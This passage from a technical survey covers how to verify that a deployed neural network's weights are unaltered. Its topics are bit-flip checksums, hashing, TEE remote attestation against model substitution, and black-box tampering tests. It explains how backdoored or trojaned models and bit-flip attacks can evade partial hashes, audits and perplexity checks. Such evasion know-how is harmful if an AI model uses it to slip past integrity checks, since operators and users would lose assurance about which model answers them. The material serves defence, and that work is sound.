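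Changes to lower bits are a bigger weakness. Flipping the second-highest bit of 5 gives 69 and a sum of 80, and both check bits stay at 0. A change of 64 goes undetected about half the time, and a change of 1 about 127 times in 128. Li and colleagues accept this because the attack they had in mind mostly hits top bits, which accounted for 913 of 1,000 flips in their trials on ResNet-18, an image classifier. On a smaller network, an attacker limited to the second-highest bit needed about 30 flips to do the damage that otherwise took ten. A third check bit, ⌊M/64⌋ mod 2, covers those flips but needs more storage.

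### What RADAR achieved on ResNet-18

Across 100 simulated attacks of ten flips each, RADAR detected about 9.6 flips on average. Detecting one flip is enough to raise the alarm, so RADAR very rarely misses an attack of this kind entirely. In a separate test on a layer of 512 weights, checked in groups of 32, all ten random top-bit flips went undetected about once in 100,000 attempts.

The undetected flips matter more for the repair, because RADAR repairs only the groups it flags. It sets every weight in a flagged group to zero, on the reasoning that most weights are already close to zero and a zeroed weight does less harm than a huge one. Ten flips reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.79% to 0.18%. With interleaving, the repair raised it to 66.33% for groups of 128 weights, 64.96% for groups of 256 and 60.69% for groups of 512.

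The paper's abstract reports that accuracy recovers to "above 69%", but none of the published results supports this. It also puts the added running time below 1%, which was true in the simulation only without interleaving. The added time was 0.58% without interleaving and 1.83% with it, and the best detection and recovery figures depend on interleaving. The storage figure of 5.6 KB is for groups of 512 weights, which gave the lowest of the three recovery figures. Groups of 128 would need four times as much storage.

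A repaired model also differs from the original. If RADAR zeroes ten groups of 512 weights, it overwrites 5,120 weights to remove ten bad ones, and the result would fail any comparison with the reference copy. That may be a sensible emergency measure in a car that can't stop to download a new model, but anyone who needs the published model still has to reload it.

### A short hash of the most vulnerable layers

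Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, criticised RADAR's sums for overlooking certain even numbers of flips. Their alternative is the Pearson hash, which produces eight bits. The program starts from a table T that lists the numbers 0 to 255 in random order. It takes the weights one at a time, combines each weight x with the running value h by exclusive-or (a bit-by-bit comparison, written ⊕), and looks up the result in the table:

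h ← T(h ⊕ x)

If one weight changes, the running value changes at that point. T never gives the same output for two different inputs, so the difference remains to the end. HASHTAG therefore catches any change to a single weight, whichever bits flipped. If several weights in a layer change, a later change may return the running value to what it would have been, with a probability of 1 in 256. For changes in two hashed layers, the chance of missing both is 1 in 65,536.

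These odds apply only if the attacker isn't trying to match the hash. Someone who knew the table and the order in which the program reads the weights could easily work out a second change that restores the original hash. HASHTAG keeps the order secret for this reason, whereas SHA-256 needs no secret.

HASHTAG saves time by hashing only the layers where bit flips would do the most damage, sometimes just one. In tests on image classifiers, Javaheripi and Koushanfar detected every attack with no false alarms, using less than 1.3 KB of storage and adding less than 1% to the running time on a small GPU. But their guarantee covers only the hashed layers, so HASHTAG would miss retraining of the last layers, as in the trojaned face model, if it hashed only earlier ones.

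### Testing a language model with a fixed question

Language models have far more weights than the classifiers in these tests, so Tahmasivand and colleagues avoid reading them all separately. Their program, LM-Fix, runs the model on a fixed test input and compares the numbers the model computes for the next token with a stored reference. A changed weight usually alters the calculations that follow it, so the final numbers no longer match exactly. The check can run after each user's request and before the answer goes out.

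They tried this on ten versions of language models with between 1 billion and 30 billion weights, flipping single bits at random 500,000 times in each. Longer test inputs caught more flips and took more time:

| Length of test input | Single flips detected | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 65.8% to 96.7% | 0.5% to 0.9% |
| 200 tokens | 91.1% to 99.8% | 1.0% to 7.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 96.8% to 99.9% | 3.5% to 28.9% |

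The LM-Fix abstract gives a detection rate above 94%, which is about the average for 200 tokens, but five of the ten models fell below it. Detection rose to nearly 100% when several bits flipped at once. LM-Fix also caught every variant of two published attacks on safety training, but that test covered only one model, with 3 billion weights.

Most of the flips the test missed were in the lowest bits and had no meaningful effect on perplexity, the measure of prediction quality used for quantized models. Tahmasivand and colleagues call them "Silent Safe Bit-Flips". "Safe" is too strong for a verifier worried about tampering, because perplexity is an average over ordinary text and a backdoor can leave it almost unchanged. Repeating the test doesn't help, because its fixed input should miss the same flips every time.

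An exact comparison also requires the model to produce identical numbers whenever nothing is wrong, which GPUs don't always do. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) reports that recomputing the same data on a GPU gave slightly different bits even in control runs with no injected faults. An operator would have to run the LM-Fix test under fixed conditions to avoid false alarms.

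LM-Fix repairs a model more faithfully than RADAR does. It stores extra data equal to 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory and uses it to recalculate the exact original values of up to 50 damaged weights in a layer, so the repaired weights should match the original digest again. This repair was more than 100 times as fast as reloading the model.

Other recent proposals for language models include *BitFlipScope* (2025), which locates and repairs damaged weights, and *Rotated Robustness* (2026), a defence that requires no retraining.

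### How often to hash everything

RADAR, HASHTAG and LM-Fix all save time by giving up some certainty of detecting a change. A full cryptographic hash avoids that loss, but it can't be checked until the whole model has been hashed, so it can't be used to verify each weight just before use. Hashing each group of weights separately would solve that, but ResNet-18 has about 23,000 groups of 512 weights, and their SHA-256 digests would take up more than 700 KB of protected memory, compared with RADAR's 5.6 KB.

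Li and colleagues rejected standard integrity checks as too slow. They timed only one, a CRC, which added 0.317 seconds to a 3.268-second run in a simulation of small Arm processors. Their argument is weaker for a modern GPU. Hashing a 16 GB language model would take about 0.18 seconds at the rate Sentry reached with SHA-3, about 11 milliseconds per gigabyte. Doing so once a minute would use 0.3% of the GPU's time. This estimate extrapolates from a smaller model, and on a busy server the hashing would compete with the model for memory access.

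Checking once a minute still lets an altered model answer questions for up to a minute. Tahmasivand and colleagues argue that long intervals are acceptable because Rowhammer is slow, citing the roughly 30 hours GPUHammer needed to produce a useful flip in one section of memory. GPUThor weakens that argument because it is much faster. It can take over a computer in 1.1 minutes, compared with 21.9 hours using GPUHammer's method, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026). Both times are for attacks without ECC, but they show that an operator can't count on an attack taking hours.

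A flipped bit normally stays flipped until something overwrites it. If the weights match their digest both before and after a batch of answers, they were very probably intact in between, unless the attacker could also restore the original values. An operator who hashes the weights periodically can therefore hold important answers until the next check passes, or at least identify which ones to withdraw if it fails.

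For a model on a server, combining ECC with a full hash every minute or so seems better than using a two-bit check value. ECC checks every read and repairs isolated bit flips, while the hash detects changes that ECC misses. RADAR and HASHTAG make more sense on small devices that must react immediately, where a full hash would take too long.

### Memory that holds no weights

An attacker may also leave the weights alone and corrupt the software that uses them. In *ObfusBFA*, Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025) describe an attack in which one flipped bit in a shared mathematics library disrupts every model that relies on it. Such bits are rare. When the researchers reversed each of 154,554 decision points in one such library, only 85 of the changes lowered an image classifier's accuracy, and another 148 caused crashes or timeouts. Their defence inserts random dummy operations so that an attacker no longer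 knows where the critical bits are. Hashing the weights can't detect a corrupted library, but LM-Fix might, because it tests the result of the whole computation.

Language models also keep temporary data that no publisher could sign. As a model reads a text, it stores intermediate results in a key-value (KV) cache, which serving software can reuse for other requests that begin with the same text. A flipped bit in the cache can therefore affect several users even though every weight is correct. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* proposes computing a checksum for each block of the cache. The CPU verifies the checksum when it schedules the block, which leaves a short gap before the GPU reads the data. Hashing on the GPU would narrow that gap. In April 2026, the researchers sent a patch to the maintainers of vLLM, a widely used serving program, who declined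 it because they did not consider the attack plausible in current deployments.

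## A distant machine that reports what it has loaded

To hash a model's weights in memory, a verifier needs access to the machine that runs the model. Customers of commercial language models usually don't have that access. They send text to a provider's servers through an application programming interface (API) and get an answer back, and they have to trust the provider about which model produced it.

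A provider could save money by quietly running a smaller or more heavily quantized model than the one it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, a paper on auditing commercial services, calls this model substitution. Quality can also drop by accident. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models in secure hardware, notes that the same model often gets quite different test results at different providers, and that a misconfigured server can be the cause.

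### An honest digest from a dishonest operator

Suppose a provider advertises an open model and, on request, sends the SHA-256 digest of its weights. Even if the digest matches the publisher's, it doesn't prove that the provider loaded the model, because the provider could have copied the digest from the publisher's page.

A customer who has the weights could make copying useless by choosing a random number and asking for the digest of

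random number ‖ weights,

where ‖ means that the second item follows directly after the first. Nobody could have computed this digest in advance, so the provider has to hash the real weights. But a file on a spare disk is enough for that. The provider can keep the original there, hash it whenever a customer asks, and answer every other request with a cheaper model.

The customer therefore needs evidence that links the digest to the program producing the answers, and the operator must not be able to forge it. In remote attestation, the machine's hardware supplies that evidence.

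### What the hardware signs

Many server processors can isolate a program, or a whole virtual machine, in a trusted execution environment (TEE), also called an enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory so that the operator's administrators and operating system can't read or alter it. It also holds a signing key that the operator is not supposed to be able to extract. A full exchange between a customer's software and an enclave has seven steps:

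1. The customer's software sends a random number, the challenge.
2. The processor has already hashed the software that it loaded when the enclave started. This hash is the measurement.
3. The measured software includes the digest of the expected weights and rejects any others.
4. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the challenge and a public key that the enclave generated.
5. The customer's software follows a chain of certificates from the signature back to the processor's manufacturer.
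6. It compares the measurement with a reference value from a source it trusts.
7. It encrypts its questions so that only the holder of the matching private key, which stays inside the enclave, can read them.

The challenge stops the operator from replaying a report that the machine produced last month, when it was still running the right model.

The measurement is reliable because the machine hashes each piece of software before running it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design for protecting models and user data on other people's servers, describes a version of this called measured boot. The hardware typically keeps a running value m and updates it for each component:

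m ← H(m ‖ H(component))

Here H is a cryptographic hash function. If an operator starts a doctored loading program, the hardware adds the program's hash to m before the program runs. The program can then add more values, but it can't feasibly return m to the value it would have had with the genuine program.

The weights need a separate check because they are usually loaded after the measurement. Tinfoil explains that attestation records the machine's state at launch, and a server loads the weights from disk afterwards. So although the speaker in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* describes the chip as hashing every bit in the memory being run, that hash usually doesn't cover the weights. The report identifies the software directly, but the weights only through the software's own check. If the software doesn't check the weights, or a bug lets other weights through, a genuine report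 can accompany the wrong model.

A measurement is also useful only once someone has established which software produces it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that all parties be able to inspect the source code, and suggest a reproducible build as one way to confirm that the running program matches it. Liu and Tsai want the same remedy for quantized files.

The public key in the report stops an operator from running the correct model in one enclave, forwarding that enclave's report to every customer and answering their questions from a different machine. Only the enclave can decrypt a question encrypted with that key, so the other machine couldn't read it.

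### DeepAttest and the marked layer

*DeepAttest* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019), an early application of trusted hardware to neural networks, was meant instead to let the maker of a device control which networks its customers ran on it. The maker puts a hidden mark, specific to that device, in the weights of each network it approves. The device's TEE checks for the mark and stops any network that lacks it.

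In their worked example, a device has the seven-bit code 0010111. The maker turns each 0 into −1 and uses the results to combine seven secret vectors at right angles to each other:

f = −u₁ − u₂ + u₃ − u₄ + u₅ + u₆ + u₇

It then trains the network for a few more rounds to minimise

L = L₀ + γ · MSE(f − Xw).

L₀ is the ordinary training error, w is a list of averaged weights from the chosen layer, X is a secret random matrix and MSE is the mean squared error. The second term trains the weights so that Xw is close to f, and γ sets how strongly the term affects training. On the device, the TEE computes Xw, compares it with each of the seven vectors and recovers the code. A single wrong bit stops the network. Marking changed the accuracy of four image classifiers by less than 0.2 percentage points.

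The TEE checks the mark when a network starts, when the operating system reports a change in the memory that holds it, and at regular intervals set by a secure timer. Checking once every 100 images added an average of 7.2% to the running time on an Intel processor and 4.4% on a GPU. The GPU figure comes from a simulation, because no GPU with a TEE was available. Small test networks raised the averages. VGG16 took only 0.7% longer on the processor.

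Checking the mark added much less overhead than moving the whole computation into the TEE, which slowed the networks on the processor by a factor of about 12. Intel's enclaves had 128 MB of memory at the time, less than the 189 MB needed for ResNet-101, an image classifier. DeepAttest copies only the marked layers into the enclave, which held between 10% and 13% of the weights in the four networks.

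DeepAttest makes this saving by checking only some layers, so, like HASHTAG, it misses changes in the others. Even in a marked layer, the check uses averages, so opposite changes to two weights in the same average cancel out, as in a plain checksum. The device stores the weights in a secret shuffled order, which makes such pairs harder to find in memory. But Chen and colleagues tested the check with random noise in the marked layer, which is weak evidence that it would catch an attacker who picks changes that cancel.

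DeepAttest runs its check on the device and sends no report to a distant customer. A matching mark means the maker approved the network for this device, so two different approved networks would both pass. Someone who wants to know exactly which model is running needs a digest.

### From the signed report to the weights

Tinfoil's service uses one. It runs each model in a virtual machine inside a TEE. The processor measures the firmware, the operating system's kernel and the command line that configures the kernel at start-up. According to Tinfoil's documentation, the processor doesn't measure the weights, but a chain of digests connects them to the report:

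signed report → kernel command line → configuration file → weights

The command line contains the SHA-256 digest of a configuration file, and the machine checks the file against this digest as it starts. The configuration file lists the root of a Merkle tree built over the weights. The company's blog post omits the file and describes the root as being directly on the command line. Either way, changing even one weight changes the measurement in the report.

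The Linux kernel's dm-verity feature, which Android phones have used since 2013 to detect altered system files, then checks data read from the disk image against the root hash. Whenever the program that runs the model reads one of the image's 4,096-byte blocks, dm-verity hashes the block and checks the result against the hash tree, up to the root. If the digests don't match, the program gets an error instead of the data.

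Each node in this tree joins 128 digests, because 128 digests of 32 bytes fill one block. Sentry's tree joined only two at a time. A 140 GB model has about 34 million blocks, but four levels are enough to reach the root. The digests add

1/128 + 1/128² + … ≈ 0.8%

to the size of the image, which agrees with the company's measurements.

Because dm-verity checks every read, it rejects any block that the operator replaced after an earlier check, which closes the time-of-check gap on the disk. It doesn't check the weights once they are in GPU memory, so it wouldn't catch a bit that flipped there. When the machine starts, it checks a signed report from each NVIDIA GPU and shuts down if a GPU isn't in its protected mode.

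In Tinfoil's own tests, loading a model from a fast disk took about 80% longer with dm-verity verification, but the check did not slow the model down after that. Building the disk image took 4 minutes 5 seconds for GPT-OSS-120B (183 GB) and 13 minutes 25 seconds for Kimi K2 (554 GB), but this happens only once per version. These figures cover only the check on the weights, not any overhead from the TEE itself.

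### Who holds the reference

The configuration file is in a public repository. An automated job computes the measurement the file should produce, signs it through Sigstore and records it in Sigstore's public log. For an open model, anyone can download the same version from Hugging Face, build the disk image and compare its root hash with the published one.

The customer's software normally checks the model's enclave only indirectly, though. Tinfoil's documentation describes a router, a program in its own enclave that passes each request to the right model. The customer's software verifies the router, and the router verifies the model's enclave against the latest release in that model's repository. If the company published a release with different weights, the router would accept it, and a customer who had verified only the router would keep using the service.

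Such a release would be on the public record, and customers can fetch a list of the releases and measurements that the router currently accepts, so secret substitution is difficult. As with signed releases, the log helps only if somebody reads it, although Tinfoil claims in its summary of the system that recording the weights in the log prevents model swapping.

The published steps also don't include a challenge from the customer, but binding the connection to the enclave's key provides most of the same protection. The private key never leaves the enclave's memory, so an impostor can't use an old report once the enclave that produced it has shut down.

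### A report that identifies only the loader

Other designs use the same hardware mainly to keep weights and questions secret. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the enclave runs a general-purpose program that loads encrypted weights. A separate key service checks the enclave's report and then releases the key that decrypts the weights. This assures the model's owner that the weights are going to an approved program on someone else's server.

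The program has to work with any model, and the designers expect operators to use the same program for many models. Its measurement would be the same for a large model and a cheap replacement, so a user who checked only the measurement couldn't tell them apart. Encryption wouldn't identify the model either, because the owner could encrypt either one. To identify it, the program would also have to put a digest of the decrypted weights in the report, or accept only weights that match a digest in its measured configuration.

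Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* likewise has the model's provider check the enclave before releasing the key. The provider ships the weights in an encrypted container image, a package that normally holds software. The user separately checks that the enclave is set up to run the approved software, which in Red Hat's description includes the model. This works if the value the user checks covers the image containing the weights.

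Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes a commercial version, Model Vault Encrypted, whose customers can confirm before sending any data that a deployment is a genuine TEE running the "exact code" they expect. On AMD processors, Cohere's client-side software checks the evidence, and on Intel processors, Intel's Trust Authority does. As with the general-purpose loader, knowing which code is running identifies the model only if that code also checks the weights. A buyer should ask any such provider which measured value would change if it replaced only the weights.

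### Hardware as an answer to model substitution

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* compares trusted hardware (TEEs) with methods that rely only on sending the model questions. Statistical tests on the answers needed many queries and failed to catch subtle substitutions. Tests on log probabilities, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, look more precise, but the same model doesn't always produce exactly the same scores on a production server. The paper concludes that software-only methods are "fundamentally unreliable" and that TEEs can provide cryptographic guarantees of a model's integrity with a modest loss of speed. The first version, from April 2025, more cautiously described this hardware as a possible route with trade-offs between security and performance.

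There is a good case for using a trusted execution environment (TEE), but the guarantee depends on what the TEE measures. A TEE running a general-purpose loader would not by itself reveal that the model had been replaced with a quantized version. The measured configuration also matters, because the software could load the right weights and then quantize them in memory, or truncate long prompts to save computation.

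Attestation also needs the provider's cooperation. A provider that intends to cheat can decline to offer it, much as an attacker can delete a signature file. Attestation therefore helps honest providers prove what they run, and it helps customers who buy only from providers that offer it. Other customers still have to rely on external tests, such as those proposed in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026).

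A customer may also need to show later which model gave a particular answer, but a report checked at the start of a connection doesn't record the questions or answers that follow. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a signed receipt that ties the model's identity to digests of one question and its answer. An auditor could check a disputed answer against the receipt. The proposal was an individual draft with an expiry date of 2 September 2026, not an agreed standard.

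### Trusting the manufacturer

Remote attestation replaces trust in the provider with trust in the company that made the processor. Anyone who obtained that company's signing keys could produce valid reports for enclaves that don't exist. Pattern Labs and Anthropic require the service provider to guarantee that no one has done this, but a provider that buys its processors from AMD or Intel can only pass on the manufacturer's assurance. When Intel also examines the evidence, as in one version of Cohere's service, the customer relies on Intel for both the processor and the check.

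Defenders of the approach can reply that a manufacturer such as AMD has much less reason to cheat than a provider, because only the provider saves money when it swaps one model for another. A verifier who hashes weights on their own computer also has to trust a processor to compute the digest correctly, but that check doesn't depend on a secret key, so a key leaked elsewhere can't make an altered model pass.

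Researchers have also published physical attacks that can defeat such hardware when the attacker has access to the machine. The operator, whom the customer doubts, has that access because the machine is in its own building. Attacking a processor takes far more skill than editing a configuration file, and a provider caught doing it could hardly blame a misconfiguration. That should deter a company looking for small savings. But an operator that extracted a signing key from one machine might use it to sign false reports for many others, so the effort would not necessarily grow with the number of servers.

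The reply is weaker still when a government or a well-funded criminal group wants control of the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a report by RAND, an American research institute, that requires TEEs to include protection against physical attacks for the models whose theft would be most dangerous. RAND is concerned with the theft of weights, but a customer who fears that a capable operator will forge reports needs the same protection.

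### Secret weights and unexamined models

Providers of closed models don't publish their weights, so customers can't compute a reference digest themselves, but they can use one that the model's owner publishes. Tinfoil lets the owner build the disk image privately and publish only its root hash, which then appears in the attested configuration. The owner can also encrypt the disk so that the hosting company never sees the weights.

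Suppose a hospital tests a private model in March and records its root. If the root is the same in June, the hospital is still using the weights it tested. If the root has changed, the hospital knows to test again, even if the provider has kept the same model name. The root doesn't help anyone reconstruct the weights, but someone with a candidate file could build an image from it and check whether the roots match. That could reveal that a supposedly private model is an unchanged copy of an open one, although altering a single weight would hide the copying.

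The root identifies a file that perhaps nobody outside the company has examined, so the hospital can't tell from it whether the model was any good to begin with. The provider could let an outside auditor inspect the weights and publish their digest, but many companies would be reluctant to hand over their most valuable property.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues propose running the audit inside a TEE instead. The provider supplies the model, the auditor supplies the test questions, and the hardware prevents either party from seeing what the other supplied. Users can then verify that the model answering them is one that passed the audit. The team has built a prototype.

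This gives the digest of a secret model some meaning, because it now refers to a file with known test results. But those results cover only the questions the auditor asked. An auditor who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger is unlikely to include it in a question, so a backdoored model could pass the audit, and the machine running it could then produce a valid report every time a customer connected.

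## Why black-box research leaves the full-access case out

A customer whose provider offers no attestation can still send the model inputs and study its answers. Papers on these black-box checks usually set white-box checks aside at the start. Le Merrer and Trédan do so in one sentence of *TamperNN*. They write that if the verifier can read the deployed model, the problem "can be solved by direct weight comparison or standard software integrity testing approaches", so it is outside their scope. They support this only by citing Collberg and Thomborson's 2002 survey, which is about protecting programs.

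Black-box researchers also have practical reasons for leaving out the full-access case. Many verifiers can't read the deployed weights, and remote attestation works only if the operator takes part. Both reasons have exceptions, but they are stronger than the claim that the full-access case is solved.

### Access to the original and access to the copy

A verifier may have full access to the original model and almost none to the deployed copy. Le Merrer and Trédan consider a company that trained a model and put it on its own devices. The company knows every original weight, but a deployed device returns only a label, such as "7" for an image of a handwritten digit.

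The company prepares a secret set of inputs, called markers, and records the label that the original gives to each. Later it sends the markers to the device, and a single different label shows that the model has changed. Le Merrer and Trédan compare four ways of choosing markers:

| Method | How the company chooses markers | What it needs from the original |
|---|---|---|
| SM | Picks test images at random | Labels |
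| GRID | Generates images of random black and white pixels | Labels |
| WGHT | Shifts every weight by a small random amount and keeps the test images whose labels change | Weights |
| BADV | Alters test images until they just cross into another class | Weights and architecture |

BADV borrows a technique that attackers use to fool image classifiers. It replaces an image x with

x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ),

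where J is the model's error on that image. This moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the error. An attacker picks a large ε, and 0.25 is enough to make a network misread 97.5% of the digits in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The company instead looks for the smallest ε that changes enough labels, which was 0.04 for the simplest network they tested. The resulting markers are just past a boundary between two classes, so a slight movement of the boundary should change their labels.

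With WGHT and BADV, the company knows enough about the original for a number-by-number comparison, but the methods still count as black-box because it can't see inside the deployed copy. Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, call this "white-box generation and black-box verification". They see little point in preparing test inputs without the original weights, since the model's owner has them. Preparing the inputs by querying a deployed model is also risky, because someone may already have altered that model.

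A digest check, by contrast, requires only a 32-byte hash of the original model, but the verifier must be able to read every weight in the deployed copy or trust something else that can.

### Who lacks access, and why

He, Zhang and Lee, in *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, consider a customer who uploads a model to a cloud service and pays for each query. In *VerIDeep* (2018), an extended version of the work, they explain that the customer has the original, which a hash check requires, but can't read or hash the uploaded copy. A digest supplied by the service would prove nothing, and the service has a reason to cheat by compressing the model. He, Zhang and Lee cite a method that shrinks VGG16 to a forty-ninth of its size and lowers its accuracy by only 0.33%.

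In *PromptLA*, by Zhang and colleagues, the publisher of an image generator can't simply hash a licensed customer's weights, because the customer is the suspect and controls the machine that holds them. Even if the licence let the publisher inspect the weights, the customer could present an untouched copy and keep using the altered one.

*Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025) deals with a verifier who has even less to work with. A buyer licenses a small model that runs on a microcontroller, a simple single-chip computer used in devices such as sensors and wearables. The model's owner keeps the weights secret, so the buyer can read neither the original weights nor the copy on the device. But the buyer has the device and can measure its power use, which varies slightly with the numbers the chip is processing.

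The lack of access is sometimes a design choice. The company in Le Merrer and Trédan's example makes the devices, so it could build a hash check into them, much as DeepAttest puts a check for a hidden mark inside the device. The owner of a licensed model could publish a digest, which doesn't reveal any weights, and let the device check its own memory against it. Neither option helps with devices already sold or with an owner who refuses to cooperate.

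Le Merrer and Trédan object to remote attestation on the grounds that it, too, requires both parties to cooperate. This requirement is a serious obstacle for a cloud customer, whose provider can decline. It matters less to a company checking its own devices, because the same company can write the software at both ends.

### Checking a model through its power use

Michscan needs no help from the model's owner. Before putting a device into service, the buyer runs the model 500 times on the same input and records the power use each time. The buyer picks one recording at random as the template, filters out noise, and calculates how closely each of the other 499 recordings correlates with the template. These correlations show how much an unaltered device's power use normally varies.

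To check the device later, the buyer records five more runs on the same input and compares them with the template. The buyer then uses the Mann–Whitney U test to estimate how likely such similarities would be if nothing had changed. If the probability is below 1 in 100,000, the buyer treats the device as altered.

Paul and Zuzak tried this on four small models with three kinds of tampering: backdoors, harmful retraining of the final layer, and changes to four weights in the final layer. With five recordings, they detected all 1,200 altered models and had no false alarms in 400 tests of unaltered ones. In a separate test, they detected all 100 models in which they had changed a single bit. Because power use reflects the calculation as well as the answer, Michscan can detect changes that leave every label the same.

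The results with three recordings are much worse. For one model, the test caught only 9 of 100 bit-flip attacks, and for another it cleared only 23 of 100 unaltered copies. The false alarms are puzzling because a threshold of 1 in 100,000 should make them rare with any number of recordings. Unaltered devices may vary in ways the test doesn't allow for, so the perfect results with five recordings need confirmation on other hardware. Paul and Zuzak used only one type of microcontroller, and their program signalled the start and end of each layer, which a sealed commercial product might not do.

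Michscan also needs a clean model for its first recordings, and Paul and Zuzak suggest model signing as one way to ensure the model is clean. Their method therefore relies on an earlier white-box check. The buyer has to make new recordings for every device and after every authorised update. A failing component or a change in the surroundings may also set off an alarm. Cloud customers can't currently use the method because they can't get power readings from the provider's servers.

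### How many queries a check needs

A verifier who sees only labels has to send enough markers to make a miss unlikely. Let p be the probability that a marker gets a different label from the altered model. As with reading a random sample of weights, the probability that s independent markers detect the change is

1 − (1 − p)ˢ.

For this to be at least c, the verifier needs

(1 − p)ˢ ≤ 1 − c, and so s ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p).

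The inequality changes direction in the last step because ln(1 − p) is negative. For 99% confidence, the verifier needs 7 markers when p = 0.5 (rounded up from 6.64) and 459 when p = 0.01 (rounded up from 458.2). Le Merrer and Trédan give 6 and 458, apparently because they rounded down. Six markers would give 98.4% confidence when p = 0.5.

When the verifier samples weights, p is the share of weights that changed. With markers, p depends on how the alteration affects the model's answers and on how well the verifier chose the inputs. The verifier doesn't know the alteration in advance, so it can't be sure that a given number of markers provides 99% confidence.

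Good markers make a large difference. Le Merrer and Trédan measured the share of markers whose labels changed, and the formula turns those shares into numbers of queries:

| Alteration | Markers | Labels that changed | Queries for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan in a digit classifier | SM (random test images) | 5.24% | 86 |
| The same trojan | GRID | 45.60% | 8 |
| Small weights set to zero in a recurrent network | BADV | 79.1% | 3 |

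GRID caught the trojan even though the verifier didn't know its trigger. Le Merrer and Trédan's explanation is that an attacker tries to preserve the model's answers to realistic images, but the class boundaries can still move elsewhere. Images of random pixels test those other areas.

The trojan figures also show that comparing labels one by one is more sensitive than comparing accuracy. The trojan lowered the classifier's accuracy by only 0.57 percentage points but changed the labels of about 5% of the test images. Some of the changes corrected mistakes or replaced one wrong label with another, so they did not lower accuracy.

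He and colleagues reduce the number of queries by choosing images that work well together. They start with an ordinary image and adjust its pixels to increase

S = Σᵢ ‖∂fᵢ(W, x)/∂W‖²,

which measures how strongly the model's outputs fᵢ respond to small changes in the weights W. They limit the adjustments so that the image still looks natural. A weight connected to an inactive unit has no effect on the output, so they pick images that together activate as many units as possible.

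Testing with one such image missed a trojan in VGG-Face 5.93% of the time, and testing with three missed it less than once in 10,000 trials. Ordinary photographs needed 38 queries to do as well. A compressed model was harder to detect, with a miss rate of 48.93% for one image and 0.04% for eight. The formula gives 0.33% for eight independent images, so choosing images that cover different units helped. However, W included only the last layer, which every attack they studied changes, so their results are weaker evidence about an attacker who leaves that layer alone.

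Bai and colleagues place their images where several classes meet, so a boundary shift in almost any direction is likely to change the label. In one of their harder tests, a single image detected 35.7% of alterations when placed where two classes met and 65.2% when placed where ten met. Five of the ten-class images detected every alteration tested on the same network.

### Changes that no test image reveals

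If p is zero, no number of queries is enough. Le Merrer and Trédan demonstrated this with an MNIST network of 669,706 weights. They set all weights below a threshold to zero and raised the threshold in steps of 0.001. At 0.003, the weights had changed, but accuracy was still 0.9849 and they found no test image whose label had changed.

At a threshold of 0.004, accuracy fell by 0.02 percentage points, a net loss of two correctly classified images out of 10,000. Some labels had therefore changed, but neither the random markers nor the WGHT markers included any of those images. In five much larger image classifiers, 100 markers of either type also missed the change when weights below 0.00001 were set to zero. A digest of the weights would have exposed all of these changes.

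Le Merrer and Trédan define two models as distinguishable only if some input gets different labels from them. By that definition, the model altered at 0.003 may not be a missed detection, because there may be no image that it and the original label differently. Nobody can check this by trying every input, because an MNIST image has 784 pixels with 256 possible shades each, which allows about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ images.

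Reordering a network's units provably preserves the output for every input, while the evidence for the network altered at 0.003 covers only 10,000 images. Zeroing a few tiny weights is probably harmless, but a trojan's maker also wants p to be as close to zero as possible on any image without the trigger. A clean result from a black-box check is therefore much weaker evidence than a matching digest.

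### When an unaltered model changes its answers

Le Merrer and Trédan claim that their checks can't produce false alarms, and He and colleagues claim the same about theirs. Both claims assume that an unaltered model always gives the same answer to the same input, which is reasonable for a simple classifier but not for many newer models.

Image generators start from random noise, so the same prompt produces different pictures each time. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare whole batches of pictures. They extract numerical features from each picture and calculate

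β = D(P‖Q) / D(P‖P′) − 1.

P and P′ describe two batches from the original model, Q describes a batch from the suspect model, and D measures how much two batches differ. If β is near zero, the suspect's batch differs from the original's about as much as the original's two batches differ from each other.

A check required roughly 130 to 1,650 pictures, depending on the alteration and the settings. Unaltered models were among the slowest to check, because the program keeps trying prompts until it finds a difference or runs out. At five seconds a picture, 1,645 pictures take more than two hours. The two versions of the method also wrongly flagged an intact copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 10% and 25% of trials. A publisher could hardly accuse a customer based on one such alarm, whereas a differing digest proves that the weights have changed.

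Language models' outputs on shared servers vary too, even without deliberate randomness. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly affect a model's log probabilities. Successive requests may also go to different GPUs. To account for this, they send the single letter "x" several times and average the log probabilities for the first token of the reply. They repeat this later and test statistically whether the averages differ by more than the usual variation.

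On 290 altered versions of five open models, their method scored 0.915, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. A test of 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, so the method's main advantage is its lower price. Hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions. The team monitored 189 commercial endpoints (the addresses where providers offer models) every hour for more than four months and found 36 likely changes across six of the ten providers.

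Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, need only the text of the reply. They look for inputs to which two tokens are almost equally good answers, much as BADV looks for images near a boundary. A language model chooses token i with probability

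exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

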